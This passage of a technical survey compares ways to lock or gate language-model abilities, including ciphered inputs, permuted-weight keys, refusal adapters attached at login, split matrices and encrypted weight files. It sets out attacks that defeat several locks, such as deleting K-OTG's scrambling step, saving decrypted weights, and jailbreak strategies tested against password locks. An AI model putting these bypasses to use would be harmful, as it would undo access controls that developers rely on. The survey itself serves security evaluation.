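Character ciphers also increase the number of tokens in a text. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) shifted every letter of a 613-character passage by three places. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the passage grew from 128 tokens to 294, a factor of 2.3.

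"Please rotate the AWS access key" has 32 characters and probably six tokens. Its enciphered form, "Cyrnfr ebgngr gur NJF npprff xrl", would have about 15 tokens at the enciphered passage's rate. An 8,192-token context window would hold only as much enciphered text as about 3,600 tokens of plain English. At $2 per million tokens, a job that costs $2 in plain text would cost about $4.60 enciphered, and each reply would take more tokens to generate.

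The extra length also makes the comparison with AlienLM less fair. Kim and Kang packed their examples into fixed-length training sequences. If Llama's tokenizer splits ciphered text at a similar rate, the same number of steps would cover less than half as much text. With a token bijection, the model receives as many tokens as before if the client sends token IDs directly, and Kim and Kang measured no slowdown.

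Length can't fully explain the character cipher's failure, though. Zheng and colleagues gave models plain English split into single characters, which left the letters unchanged but made sequences four or five times longer than usual. Even without further training, the models had surprisingly high retention, meaning the raw share of the original score, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Retention, words split at random | Retention, single characters | MMLU, normal → single characters | GSM8K, normal → single characters |
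|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 71.7 → 64.4 | 87.3 → 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 68.2 → 44.2 | 82.0 → 66.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.5 → 30.4 | 73.9 → 38.1 |

Finer splitting generally hurt performance more, and the loss was large for Llama and OLMo. But a model given "a-c-c-e-s-s" can use the spelling it learned in pretraining, while one given "n-p-p-r-f-f" must also learn which letter stands for which. Zheng and colleagues tested a known tokenizer used in an unusual way, so their results don't show that models can read secret codes without training.

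Their models also had the advantage of replying in ordinary tokens, which a model locked with an input encoding lacks because its replies are encoded too. The models kept more of their performance on short written answers than on multiple choice, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model recovers as it reads its own normal text.

Splitting text in unusual ways can even improve accuracy. Splitting it into single characters raised Llama 3.1's accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%, and at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. A secret cipher is unlikely to produce the same gains, because it hides the familiar spellings that probably made them possible.

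#### Learning a cipher from the prompt

A much larger model might pick up a cipher without training. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1. The researchers replaced the letters in ten languages, including French, Turkish and Hindi, and presented the enciphered text as newly discovered languages. The prompt supplied word meanings, three worked examples and notes on grammar.

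With aids for reading the cipher, GPT-5.1's translations of enciphered text into English averaged 42 on chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences from 0 to 100. It scored 61 on the same languages without the cipher, and 26 with the cipher but no aids, when its output was unrelated to the input. The aids therefore recovered a little under half of that 35-point difference. Asking the model to work out the cipher before translating reduced its score to 36.

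Writing in the cipher was harder than reading it. An automatic grader gave its worst possible score to 99% of translations into the cipher, compared with 88% of translations into English. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam benchmark, GPT-5.1 also scored far lower than on ordinary text, and it did best when it translated the question into English before answering. This suggests that reasoning in an unfamiliar code adds difficulty beyond that of understanding the question.

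Given these experiments, a company probably couldn't skip the training and explain its cipher in the prompt instead. The experiments don't predict how well fine-tuning would work, because Bafna and colleagues changed no weights and used only three examples, while Kim and Kang used hundreds of thousands.

### NOIR's losses on code

Nguyen and colleagues tested NOIR, the system with a private vocabulary and private outer layers, on HumanEval and on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They counted only the first attempt at each problem.

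With CodeLlama 7B and a privacy budget of ε = 13, NOIR solved 41.7% of MBPP and 45.8% of HumanEval, at most about 1 point below the same split model fine-tuned without the private vocabulary. At ε = 1, where the privacy guarantee is strong, it solved 32.2% and 31.1%, about 10 and 15 points below that baseline. Ten attempts per problem raised the success rates to about 50%, but the customer then pays for ten programs and needs tests to find one that works.

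NOIR also needed a lot of data. CodeQwen1.5 7B, a stronger model, scored 39.2% on MBPP after training on 18,000 examples, against a reference score of 67.9%. With 376,000 examples it reached 59.3%, but the customer's estimated cloud bill for training rose from $152 to $2,394. Nguyen and colleagues describe the 67.9% once as the original model's score and once as the tuned baseline's, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the privacy measures.

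Raising ε to 27 increased the MBPP score to 65.2%. On BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks, NOIR scored 31.1% and the original model 31.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The abstract gives a higher BigCodeBench score, 38.7%, with nearly the same relative loss. However, the mathematical privacy guarantee, already weak at ε = 13, is practically meaningless at ε = 27.

Comparing NOIR with AlienLM supports the earlier conclusion about access to the weights. A NOIR customer can retrain the outer layers around the altered embeddings, and loses little benchmark performance when ε is high and data are plentiful. The two methods can't be ranked directly, because NOIR is tested mainly on code and AlienLM has no plain-text reference for code.

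### Larger and newer models

The largest models in these fine-tuning experiments have 32 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues report that a NOIR version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 83.6% on MBPP and 85.4% on HumanEval, but they give no reference scores alongside. In a pilot with Qwen3 32B, the NOIR version scored 66.5 in reasoning, compared with 48.2 on the public leaderboard, and 41.3 in language tasks, compared with 55.0. The NOIR version was trained on 2.7 million extra examples, so its gains are weak evidence of how the encoding affects performance.

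None of these studies fine-tuned a current frontier model on a secret encoding and compared it with a tuned baseline. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models lose less performance. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models handled odd tokenisation better, and the larger Qwen model learned a random bijection much better than the smaller one. But with AlienLM, the larger Qwen model had the larger authorised loss.

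Long tasks are the biggest gap in the benchmark evidence, because a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU can't measure how an encoding affects them. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and they work as agents that read files and run commands. Small decoding errors have more chances to accumulate if the model reasons in the encoding, but if it reasons in plain English, anyone who can see the reasoning can read much of the request. An agent also needs exact file names and commands, so the client has to decode every action and encode every result without a mistake.

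## Keys that rearrange the model's weights

Input encodings reduce accuracy mostly because the model has to relearn what its tokens mean. A weight key avoids this by rearranging the model's weights and leaving the text unchanged. The rearranged model contains the same weight values as the published one, but it has abilities that the published one lacks.

### Hiding one image network inside another

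Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, showed that one set of weights can hold two unrelated networks. Their method, TrojanNet, shuffles all the weights within each layer of an image classifier using a secret permutation. The network learns a public task with the weights in their original order and a secret task with the weights shuffled. Each training step adjusts the shared weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

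Sharing the weights between tasks barely reduced accuracy. A standard image network scored 94.5% on CIFAR-10 when trained on that task alone, and 94.3% when the same weights were also used to classify CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories. When trained on four tasks, it scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10.

Guo and colleagues mainly asked whether an inspector could detect a company's model that an industrial spy was smuggling out inside a harmless one. They prove that deciding whether any permutation of a network's weights makes it good at a given secret task is NP-complete, so no known efficient method solves every case. A particular key may still be unsafe, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in the cases that come up in practice.

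### Swapping parts between layers

El Feghali and colleagues use the same idea to control access to language models. Their tiered models run in a public configuration, with the weights as released, or in a keyed configuration. The key is a list of swaps that affects about 5% of the parameters. It moves whole working parts:

- An attention head, which gathers information from earlier tokens, changes places with a head in another layer.
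- A neuron, together with its incoming and outgoing weights, changes places with a neuron in another layer.

Swapping two neurons between layers changes the model's output, but swapping them within one layer doesn't, because the layer adds up its neurons' outputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Suppose a toy model has two layers with one neuron each. It starts with h = 3, and each layer adds its neuron's output to h. Neuron A outputs max(0, h) and neuron B outputs max(0, h − 4).

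| Configuration | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A: 3 + max(0, 3) = 6 | B: 6 + max(0, 6 − 4) = 8 |
| Keyed | B: 3 + max(0, 3 − 4) = 3 | A: 3 + max(0, 3) = 6 |

The public configuration gives 8 and the keyed one gives 6. Making the same swap again restores the original model. According to the download page for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, one of the released models, removing the key returns every weight to its exact original value. The page also includes the key, since this release is for research and does not protect anything.

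El Feghali and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The smaller model's key, which consists of roughly 2,200 neuron swaps and a few head swaps, would take up 5.85 KiB in its most compact form. Applying a key takes a few milliseconds on models of this size.

A developer can't add a key like this to a finished model such as Llama or Qwen. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped parts that made up 5% of Qwen3 8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer has to pretrain a model from scratch to work in both configurations.

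### Training both configurations

Let S be the parts that the key moves and R the rest of the model. L_pub is the ordinary next-token loss on public text in the public configuration, and L_key is the loss on the same text in the keyed configuration. Pretraining adjusts the two groups of parameters using different gradients:

gradient for R = ½ ∇L_pub + ½ ∇L_key

gradient for S = ∇L_key

Training therefore adjusts the movable parts only for the keyed configuration. In the public configuration they sit in the wrong layers, and the rest of the model learns to work around them. This matters in the next stage, when the developer changes the movable parts again and wants to avoid damaging the public model.

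In that second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on private data, with the key applied. The loss is

L_private + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

The KL term measures how far the public configuration's next-token probabilities on public text have drifted from their values after pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues set its weight β to 0.1. A larger β protects the public configuration better but makes it harder for the keyed configuration to learn the private material.

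Replacing the KL term with ordinary training on public text in both configurations saves memory because it doesn't require keeping a copy of the pretrained model. With this change, the keyed configuration learned Spanish better, but the public one drifted slightly more.

Both configurations learn from the same public text during pretraining, so the key can only protect what the developer adds afterwards. If that text contains a good deal of virology, the public configuration will acquire that knowledge too. A developer who wants to reserve a dangerous capability for the keyed configuration would first have to remove the relevant material from the pretraining data.

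### What the key unlocks

El Feghali and colleagues used harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They first trained the 650M model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish web text. With the key, its loss on Spanish fell steadily and its loss on English stayed level. Without the key, neither changed much. Given "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), the public configuration kept repeating the prompt. The keyed configuration continued "una de las ciudades de la provincia de Madrid" ("one of the cities in the province of Madrid"), which is good Spanish but doesn't name the capital. An experiment with Portuguese gave a similar pattern of losses.

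For the second test, they trained the 650M model to follow instructions and used another language model to judge its answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. The win rate was above 85% with the key and about 15% without it. They don't name the model whose answers it was compared with. The judge was probably comparing the two configurations with each other, because the keyed model's rate started at about 50% and the two final rates add up to about 100%. If so, the 85% means that the keyed model usually beat its own public version, which doesn't show that a 650M model is good at following instructions.

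El Feghali and colleagues got the clearest result by training the 180M model, about 27 times over, on biographies they wrote of 400 fictitious people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The model recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

Another model, with 180M parameters, has three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish. Each level includes the ones below it, so a user with access to Spanish also gets German and Turkish. Training on the later languages did not erase the earlier ones, and the public model's loss on English barely changed.

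The paper, its appendices and the TLM-70M page report no standard benchmark scores, such as MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag or GSM8K, for any of these tiered models. The only MMLU scores are for the damaged Qwen model. Models this small would score close to chance on MMLU, but easier tests such as ARC-Easy could have shown whether key holders lose any general ability. Without benchmark scores, nobody can calculate how many points key holders lose or compare that loss with AlienLM's.

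### What a tiered model costs

The 180M tiered model needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model of the same design to reach the same loss on public text. Training also requires running the model in both configurations, which roughly doubles the computation if done at every step. Running the keyed configuration only once every 20 steps adds about 5%, and the resulting keyed model was nearly as good.

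If the 6% figure also holds for the sparser schedule, the total is about 11% more computation than ordinary pretraining (1.06 × 1.05 ≈ 1.11). However, El Feghali and colleagues used the doubled schedule for their main experiments. They checked that models trained on sparser schedules still needed the key to use Spanish, but they don't report attacks on those models.

Key holders seem to lose little performance on the private task. After training on 2 billion tokens of Spanish, the keyed 180M model had about the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on the same text. The ordinary model is a weak baseline, though, because El Feghali and colleagues updated only the same small share of its parameters as in the keyed model. Full fine-tuning might have reached a lower loss.

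The key is also much smaller than an adapter that teaches the model Spanish equally well. For the 180M model, such an adapter is about 3 MiB, 560 times the size of the key. For the 650M model the ratio is 859, and El Feghali and colleagues project that it would exceed 7,000 at 100 billion parameters. These ratios assume an ideal encoding of the key, which the researchers haven't implemented.

A key's smaller size is a weak reason to prefer it, though. Sending a customer 3 MiB is easy, and even the projected 1.9 GiB adapter for a 100-billion-parameter model is small compared with the model. The adapter also has a security advantage, because withholding it keeps the private ability out of the public download. Everyone who downloads a tiered model receives that ability in scrambled form and can use it if the key leaks.

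### Attacks on the key

El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks on published weights. In the first, the attacker has half of the 400 biographies but no key, and fine-tunes the whole public configuration on that half. The model memorised those 200 within a few passes through the data. After 100 passes it still couldn't recall anything from the other 200, and did no better than models that had never seen any of the biographies. By contrast, training on a few examples can recover the hidden abilities of password-locked models.

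Invented facts are hard to recover with this attack, because knowing one person's salary doesn't help in guessing another's. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) ran the same kind of test on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They retrained the models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. For facts learned in pretraining, this brought back at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. For random birthdays learned in fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept the figure below 35%. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make a defence look stronger than it is. That warning applies to the biographies, which were also learned in fine-tuning.

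However, the test can sometimes recover invented facts that a model suppresses. When Deeb and Roger trained a model to suppress certain birthdays still stored in its weights, retraining it on some of them raised accuracy on the rest from 35% to 83%. The tiered model's result of zero is therefore good evidence that its public configuration isn't merely suppressing facts it could otherwise output.

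A general skill is easier for an attacker to replace. Someone who wants the public configuration to write Spanish can train it on freely available Spanish text. The ordinary 180M model learned the language about as well as the keyed one did, so this attacker would probably succeed without accessing the hidden ability. A weight key protects a skill like this only if the necessary training data or computing power is hard to get. That may be true of some dangerous specialized skills, but it isn't true of Spanish or instruction-following.

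The hidden skill might even help the attacker. An evaluator could test this by training the public configuration and a never-locked model on small amounts of Spanish and comparing how fast they learn. El Feghali and colleagues made this comparison only for the biographies.

#### Knowing part of the key

In the second attack, the attacker knows some of the swaps. El Feghali and colleagues applied from 5% to 100% of the key's swaps, with 100 random selections at each level. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the attacker knew more than 90% of the swaps, and then rose steeply.

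This makes the key hard to guess piece by piece, since an attacker who watches recall sees no sign of progress. But a person who leaks a key will usually leak the whole file. Recall is also a crude signal, because a model's loss can improve well before it gets a complete answer right. The paper doesn't report how the loss changed as more of the key was applied. Small improvements in loss might guide an attacker, since MaungMaung and Kiya's search for image keys worked by keeping each change that helped a little.

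An attacker trying something similar on a tiered model wouldn't need private data. The correct key produces a model that is also good at ordinary English, so the attacker could score a guess on any English text. It isn't known whether a few correct swaps would improve that score. They might make it worse, because the public configuration already works well and every swap disturbs it. El Feghali and colleagues say they haven't tested a structured search and have no cryptographic proof of security.

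#### Finding the altered parts

The third attack uses weight size to find the neurons that the key moves. After private training, these neurons tend to have smaller weights than their neighbours. If an attacker knows how many neurons to look for and picks those with the smallest weights in each layer, about 54% of the picks are right in the biography model, compared with about 5% for random picks.

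A small penalty on large weights may explain this. El Feghali and colleagues applied it to the movable parts during private training but left it out when they built the three-key model, where the same attack on neurons was right only 33% of the time. If the penalty is the cause, the developer can easily weaken this clue.

Even someone with a perfect list of the movable parts would still need to work out which ones to swap, and the 180M model would have about 2²³⁰⁰⁰ possible pairings. But the weights may contain clues to the pairings too. A neuron that is stored in layer 3 but works in layer 9 when the key is applied might have weights more like those of layer 9. El Feghali and colleagues don't test for this.

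Attacks on other scrambled models are a reason for caution. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports an attack on scrambled weights that recovered versions almost as useful to an attacker as the originals. The attack relied on the public pretrained model from which the scrambled one was made. A tiered model trained from scratch has no such public original.

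### Encrypting neurons

A developer who can't afford to pretrain a model could encrypt parts of an existing one. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) identifies the neurons that matter most for each task and encrypts them with keys specific to that task. Everyone downloads the same file, but each user can decrypt only the neurons for the tasks they have permission to use, and the software removes the rest.

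This method needs no retraining, and Wang and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as how often a model correctly predicts the next token in text from each task. When they locked health, email and code in Gemma 2 27B, accuracy fell from 82% to 37% on code and from 54% to 22% on health. Accuracy on the permitted tasks also fell, by 3.7 points on mathematics and 4.1 on stories, more than the 2% limit stated in the paper's abstract.

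Someone without a key can't use the model, so a developer who wants a public version has to give everybody a basic key. Wang and colleagues calculate that restoring a locked task would mean searching through 2¹²⁸ keys, but that figure applies only to decrypting the missing neurons. An attacker with a basic key has a partly working model and could try to retrain what remains without decrypting anything.

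### K-OTG and its removable scrambler

The software in Khan's K-OTG also changes the model's internal values, but it doesn't move the weights. The model's output layer calculates the probability of each possible next token from a list of values called the hidden state, h. If the user has no key, the software first multiplies h by a secret matrix T, which reorders the values, flips some of their signs and then reflects the result three times. With only the first two operations, the list (3, 5) might become (5, 3) and then (−5, 3). The output layer can't calculate meaningful probabilities from the transformed h.

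With the right key, the inverse matrix cancels the scrambling:

h T T⁻¹ = h

The software creates a new T for every request. Khan checked the cancellation by running six prompts with five different matrices each, and the authorised answers never changed.

Because the scrambling cancels exactly, it shouldn't reduce accuracy for authorised users, apart from tiny rounding errors. Any further loss should come from the fine-tuning that installs the keys. After this training, Llama 3.2 3B did much worse on GSM8K, but Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 7 correct answers out of 20 to 8. Both models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and their summaries matched the reference summaries much more closely than before. Khan didn't fine-tune the models without a lock for comparison, and the other tests were as small as the GSM8K one.

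Without a key, both models scored zero on summarising and mathematics. These scores are little evidence that the scrambler works, because the software returns a block marker to unauthorised users instead of generating an answer, so any model would score zero. Khan also ran the scrambled models on ordinary text. Llama's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, rose from 26 to over a million, so the scrambler clearly works while it is running.

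Anyone who has the code and the weights can turn this lock off. For an authorised user, the software multiplies the hidden state by T and T⁻¹, which leaves it unchanged, so deleting that step gives the same result. The attacker doesn't need to find T or the server secret that generates it.

After that, the only protection left is Khan's training of the models to output the block marker when a prompt lacks a key. This is an ordinary secret-phrase lock, and the attacker may not have to guess the phrase. The software stores the keys' token sequences to recognise them in prompts, and anyone with the files can read those sequences.

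A tiered model has no such step to delete, because its public file contains only ordinary weights in an order that works. K-OTG makes sense only where users can't access the files. Khan recommends letting a trusted service decide who is authorised, in which case the server provides most of the protection.

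## Keeping part of the model or the access check on a server

Most of the locks described so far give the user a complete model and rely on a secret to block some of its abilities. A developer can instead withhold permission to use a feature, some of the weights, or the key to an encrypted file. This can be much stronger, because studying the file doesn't reveal what was withheld. But users lose some of the benefits of open weights, such as working offline, keeping prompts private and modifying the model.

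### Locket: refusals attached at login

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, describe a lock for a chatbot company that wants to sell features such as mathematics or database queries separately. Most adapters add an ability to a model, but a Locket adapter takes one away. The base model can do everything, and each adapter makes it refuse one feature. When a client logs in, the server does the following:

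1. It looks up which features the client has paid for.
2. It adds together the adapters for all the other features.
3. It scales the sum down if the combined effect is too strong.
4. It attaches the result to the base model for that session.

Customers have no secret phrase to guess or pass on, though they can still share accounts. Adding a feature requires only one new adapter, while training a separate model for every combination of N locked features would require 2ᴺ − 1 models.

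He et al. train each adapter to stay close to the base model on ordinary questions and to refuse questions about the locked feature. To prepare the adapter for jailbreaks, they search for the small change to the model's internal values that makes it most likely to answer each training example, then train the adapter to refuse despite that change.

Each adapter pushes the model towards refusal, so adding several together can make it answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He et al. tried eight standard ways to merge adapters. Seven made the model refuse nearly everything, including requests for the features it was supposed to provide, and the eighth failed to lock the other features.

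Their solution limits the largest singular value of the merged adapter in each layer, which is the most that the adapter's matrix can stretch any input. Let ΔWᵢ be the change that adapter i makes to a layer, ΔW the sum of the changes being merged, and ‖ ‖ the largest singular value. The limit for the layer is

C = τ × the largest ‖ΔWᵢ‖ of any single adapter

If ‖ΔW‖ is greater than C, the server multiplies the whole of ΔW by C / ‖ΔW‖.

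Suppose a layer has only two directions. The mathematics adapter stretches them by 2.0 and 0.5, and the database adapter by 1.5 and 1.0, so their sum stretches them by 3.5 and 1.5. With τ = 0.8, the limit is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. The server therefore multiplies the sum by 1.6/3.5, or about 0.46, and the merged adapter stretches the two directions by 1.6 and 0.69. This keeps refusal from building up in the first direction. But the stretch in the second is now 0.69, down from 1.0 in the database adapter alone, which suggests how a lock might start to fail when the server merges many adapters.

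He and colleagues chose τ separately for each combination of features, with values from 0.45 to 0.9, so adding a feature takes more work than training one adapter. They chose these values using 100 examples from each test set, which may have slightly inflated the results.

### What Locket costs paying users

These are the scores for Llama 3 8B when Locket locks one feature at a time. Mathematics and MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers. The scores for database queries and summaries measure word overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

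| Ability tested | Original model | Mathematics locked | Database queries locked | Summaries locked | MMLU locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| Database queries | 88 | 92 | 0 | 93 | 89 |
| Summaries | 32 | 34 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| MMLU | 67 | 64 | 71 | 68 | 0 |

Models locked with Locket, including the mathematics model DeepSeek-7B-Math, score zero on every locked feature. On MMLU, the zero reflects refusals, not lost knowledge. DeepSeek-7B-Math originally scored 53 on MMLU, and it scored between 50 and 53 when Locket locked a feature other than MMLU.

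The main loss is in Llama's mathematics score, which falls from 28 to 22 when MMLU is locked. MMLU includes mathematics questions, so a model that learns to refuse MMLU also learns to refuse some mathematics. Locking database queries as well lowers the score to 21. The total drop of 7 points is a quarter of the original score, though He et al. count it as a 7% loss of utility. A company would have to choose features that overlap as little as possible.

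Locking more features also causes more problems. With seven features locked, DeepSeek-7B-Math still answered 10% of the locked law questions correctly, down from 35%, and its score on philosophy, which was not locked, fell from 49 to 34. The larger Llama 3 70B lost 6 points on MMLU when Locket locked the other three features.

Attaching an adapter takes about a second at the start of a session and doesn't slow the replies. Each adapter is less than 2% the size of the model.

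### The comparison with a password lock

He and colleagues compared Locket with a password lock based on the method of Greenblatt and colleagues, which they changed so that the model refuses instead of giving weak answers. With mathematics locked on DeepSeek-7B-Math, the password version lost 12 of its original 23 points on summaries, while Locket lost none. When they locked both mathematics and database queries, the password version still scored 35 on mathematics, close to the original 40.

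On Llama 3 8B, the password lock did even worse. Locking mathematics cut the MMLU score from 67 to 6 and the score for database queries from 88 to 1. The model evidently refused almost everything. This is probably a fault in this baseline's training and not a general property of password locks, because Liu and colleagues' medical lock lowered the same model's MMLU score by only about a point.

The two locks also differed greatly under attack. He and colleagues used four kinds of adversarial prompt:

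- prompts containing many examples of answered questions
- strings of characters optimised to make the model comply
- prompts that another language model revises repeatedly
- prompts from a system that learns which jailbreak strategies work

These attacks succeeded against the password lock in 12% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, the feature and the attack, and against Locket in at most 5%. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no refusal wording, even if the answer was wrong.

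Locket's adapters were trained against attacks and the password lock wasn't, so the comparison doesn't show that a server check is inherently harder to jailbreak than a password. Nobody has given a password lock the same training and repeated the test. The server's clear advantages are that an attacker has no password to steal and that the company can change what a customer may use without retraining anything.

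All these results assume that attackers can only send prompts and read replies. The base model on the server is complete, so if the company published it, anyone could run it without the adapters and use every feature. Publishing a copy with the adapters merged in would be little better, since He and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning has reactivated locked features in models with published weights. Locket is therefore a way to sell access to a closed model, and it offers none of the benefits of an open release.

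### The other LOCKET

The system by Shaaban and Elmahallawy described earlier has the same name but is unrelated. Its server uses an adapter that reveals personal data or one that masks it, depending on a secret first token. An authorised user should lose almost nothing compared with ordinary fine-tuning, because the software removes the token before generating the reply and the revealing adapter is just trained on the original records.

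Their only measure of usefulness is perplexity, which for Llama 3.2 1B on European human rights cases was 5.89 with the key and 11.01 without it. Part of that gap probably comes from names and dates, because a model that has learned to write a mask in their place will predict the real ones badly. The scores don't show how well either adapter handles general tasks such as those in MMLU.

The masking is incomplete. An attacker using the model to pick the right name out of 50 candidates succeeded 29% of the time with the key and 12% without it, compared with 2% for guessing. It was much harder to extract personal details from text the model wrote unprompted. Across 15,000 such texts, attackers recovered 46 real details with the key and 3 without it.

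Choosing the adapter added less than 4% to the time for a complete reply, but it took 22 of the 44 milliseconds needed to produce the first token. Only the base model, which contains none of the private data, could be an open download.

### SLIP: withholding the strongest part of each matrix

A company may want customers' machines to do most of the computing without giving them a usable model. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, divide the model's most important weight matrices between a trusted server and the user's machine. They first write each matrix W as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

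W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each σ is a singular value, the strength of one pattern in the matrix, and u and v are the lists of numbers that define that pattern. The server keeps the few strongest patterns, which sum to Wₛ, and the user's machine gets the rest, which sum to Wᵤ. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ten patterns withheld, the server's share takes about 82,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix.

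A user who could see enough inputs and outputs of a divided layer could solve a set of equations for the missing part. The server therefore adds a list of random numbers, r, to the layer's input, a, before sending it. The user's machine multiplies what it receives by Wᵤ. The server then subtracts Wᵤr, which it worked out in advance, and adds its own share:

Wᵤ(a + r) − Wᵤr + Wₛa = Wa

As an example with single numbers, suppose W is 5, split into 4 for the server and 1 for the user. The input is 3 and the random number is 10. The server sends 3 + 10 = 13, and the user's machine returns 1 × 13 = 13. The server subtracts 1 × 10 to get 3, then adds 4 × 3 to get 15, which is 5 × 3.

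Since the random numbers cancel, authorised users should get the same accuracy as from the original model. The model as shipped is useless without the server. In tests on Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, removing fewer than ten patterns from certain matrices in a single block of layers raised perplexity from about 10 into the thousands. When Refael and colleagues fine-tuned exposed versions of Phi-2 on public data, they saw limited recovery in versions that left 92% to 97.5% of the work to the user's machine.

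#### Delay, server work and gaps in the proof

Refael and colleagues simulated the delay for a simplified Llama 2 with a third of its layers split between the user's machine and a server. Computation took 150 milliseconds on the user's machine and less than 1 millisecond on the server, while data transfer took 71 milliseconds. If these figures are for one token, data transfer alone would add about 36 seconds to a 500-token reply. A real network might be faster or slower, and the simulation left out the attention layers.

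The server does only 1.5% of the operations during a reply, but it must also do other work, which it can do in advance when it is less busy. It needs new random numbers each time, and calculating Wᵤr takes as many multiplications as the user's machine does for that matrix. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computation.

The security proof covers a user who follows the procedure and tries to learn from the messages, but not a thief who controls the machine and sends back false values. The procedure also sends a divided layer's output to the user's machine unmasked if the next layer is undivided. If the user's machine also computed that layer's input, it would appear to have both sides of the equation that the masking is meant to hide. Dividing several consecutive layers would make this harder to exploit.

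SLIP lets the company use its customers' hardware, but it keeps few of the other benefits of an open release. The model needs a connection for every reply, and the server receives the user's input, so a hospital could not use it to keep patient records on its own machines.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment could take the server's place. This is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its contents. The developer can send secret weights to it, and the user can run the model locally without a network delay at every layer.

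*ProDiF* (Zhou, Duan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a model's most critical weights in this protected area and puts altered ones in ordinary memory. Authorised users run the model with the real weights. Someone who copies the ordinary memory gets a model with close to random accuracy on its original task.

Zhou and colleagues also want to stop thieves from adapting a stolen model to a new task. Early parts of a network often detect features useful for many tasks, so a copy that fails at its original task may still be a good starting point for another. Their method reduced this usefulness by 74.65%. Because that figure measures transfer to new tasks, it can't be compared with points lost on a benchmark.

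This arrangement keeps more of the benefits of an open release than SLIP does, because prompts can stay on the user's machine and the model may work offline. But it runs only on suitable hardware, and the user can't freely inspect or retrain the protected weights. Refael and colleagues criticise an earlier design of this kind because trusted hardware is vulnerable to physical attacks and too expensive for consumer devices. The weights outside the protected area also need to be useless by themselves. Shuffling them may not be enough, because the 2026 attack recovered usable weights from scrambled ones.

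### Encrypted files

Encryption is a simpler way to control who can load a model. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds it to Safetensors, a common file format for model weights. The software encrypts each weight matrix with a separate key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. Anyone can download the file and read the names and sizes of the matrices, but not their values. When an authorised user opens the file, the loading program requests the master key from a key service. The service checks the developer's rules, such as which machines may run the model, before releasing the key.

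Decryption restores the original weights exactly, so authorised users should lose no accuracy. If the developer encrypts every weight matrix, people without the key have no working model. The developer can also encrypt only some of the matrices, such as the ones that fine-tuning changed, and leave the rest public.

The delay comes almost entirely from loading. These are the results for the Qwen3 models with Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used program for running models:

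| Model | Loading time, ordinary file → encrypted (seconds) | Speed, ordinary file → encrypted (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.2 → 2.7 | 23.2 → 22.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.6 → 25.6 | 22.0 → 22.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.2 → 107.7 | 10.3 → 10.4 |

With vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, the largest model took 112 seconds to load instead of 8. Most of the extra time went to copying data in memory. Decrypting one matrix of about 300 megabytes took only 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds needed to load it, so better software could reduce the delay considerably.

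#### Why the weights are exposed once the model runs

An ordinary processor can't multiply by an encrypted weight, so the program has to decrypt the weights and put them in memory. CryptoTensors decrypts each matrix when the program first uses it and keeps the decrypted copy. Someone who controls the machine can read the decrypted weights from memory or change the program so that it writes them to disk.

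An authorised user may not need to do that, because the CryptoTensors function for saving a model writes an unencrypted file unless the caller supplies encryption settings. The user could presumably load the protected model and save an unencrypted copy with a few lines of code. The user can also delete any rule that the loading program checks locally, like the signature check described earlier.

Zhu and colleagues claim protection only against people who have the file but not the key. That protection is useful if someone steals a hard disk or downloads a leaked file, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from making a copy that works without requesting the key again.

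To close this gap, the key service could release the key only to trusted hardware, which would decrypt the weights inside its protected area. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, is another possibility. But Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a model with about 100 million parameters needed several minutes for a single pass, and generating text takes at least one pass per token.

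### Slower weights and the OML proposal

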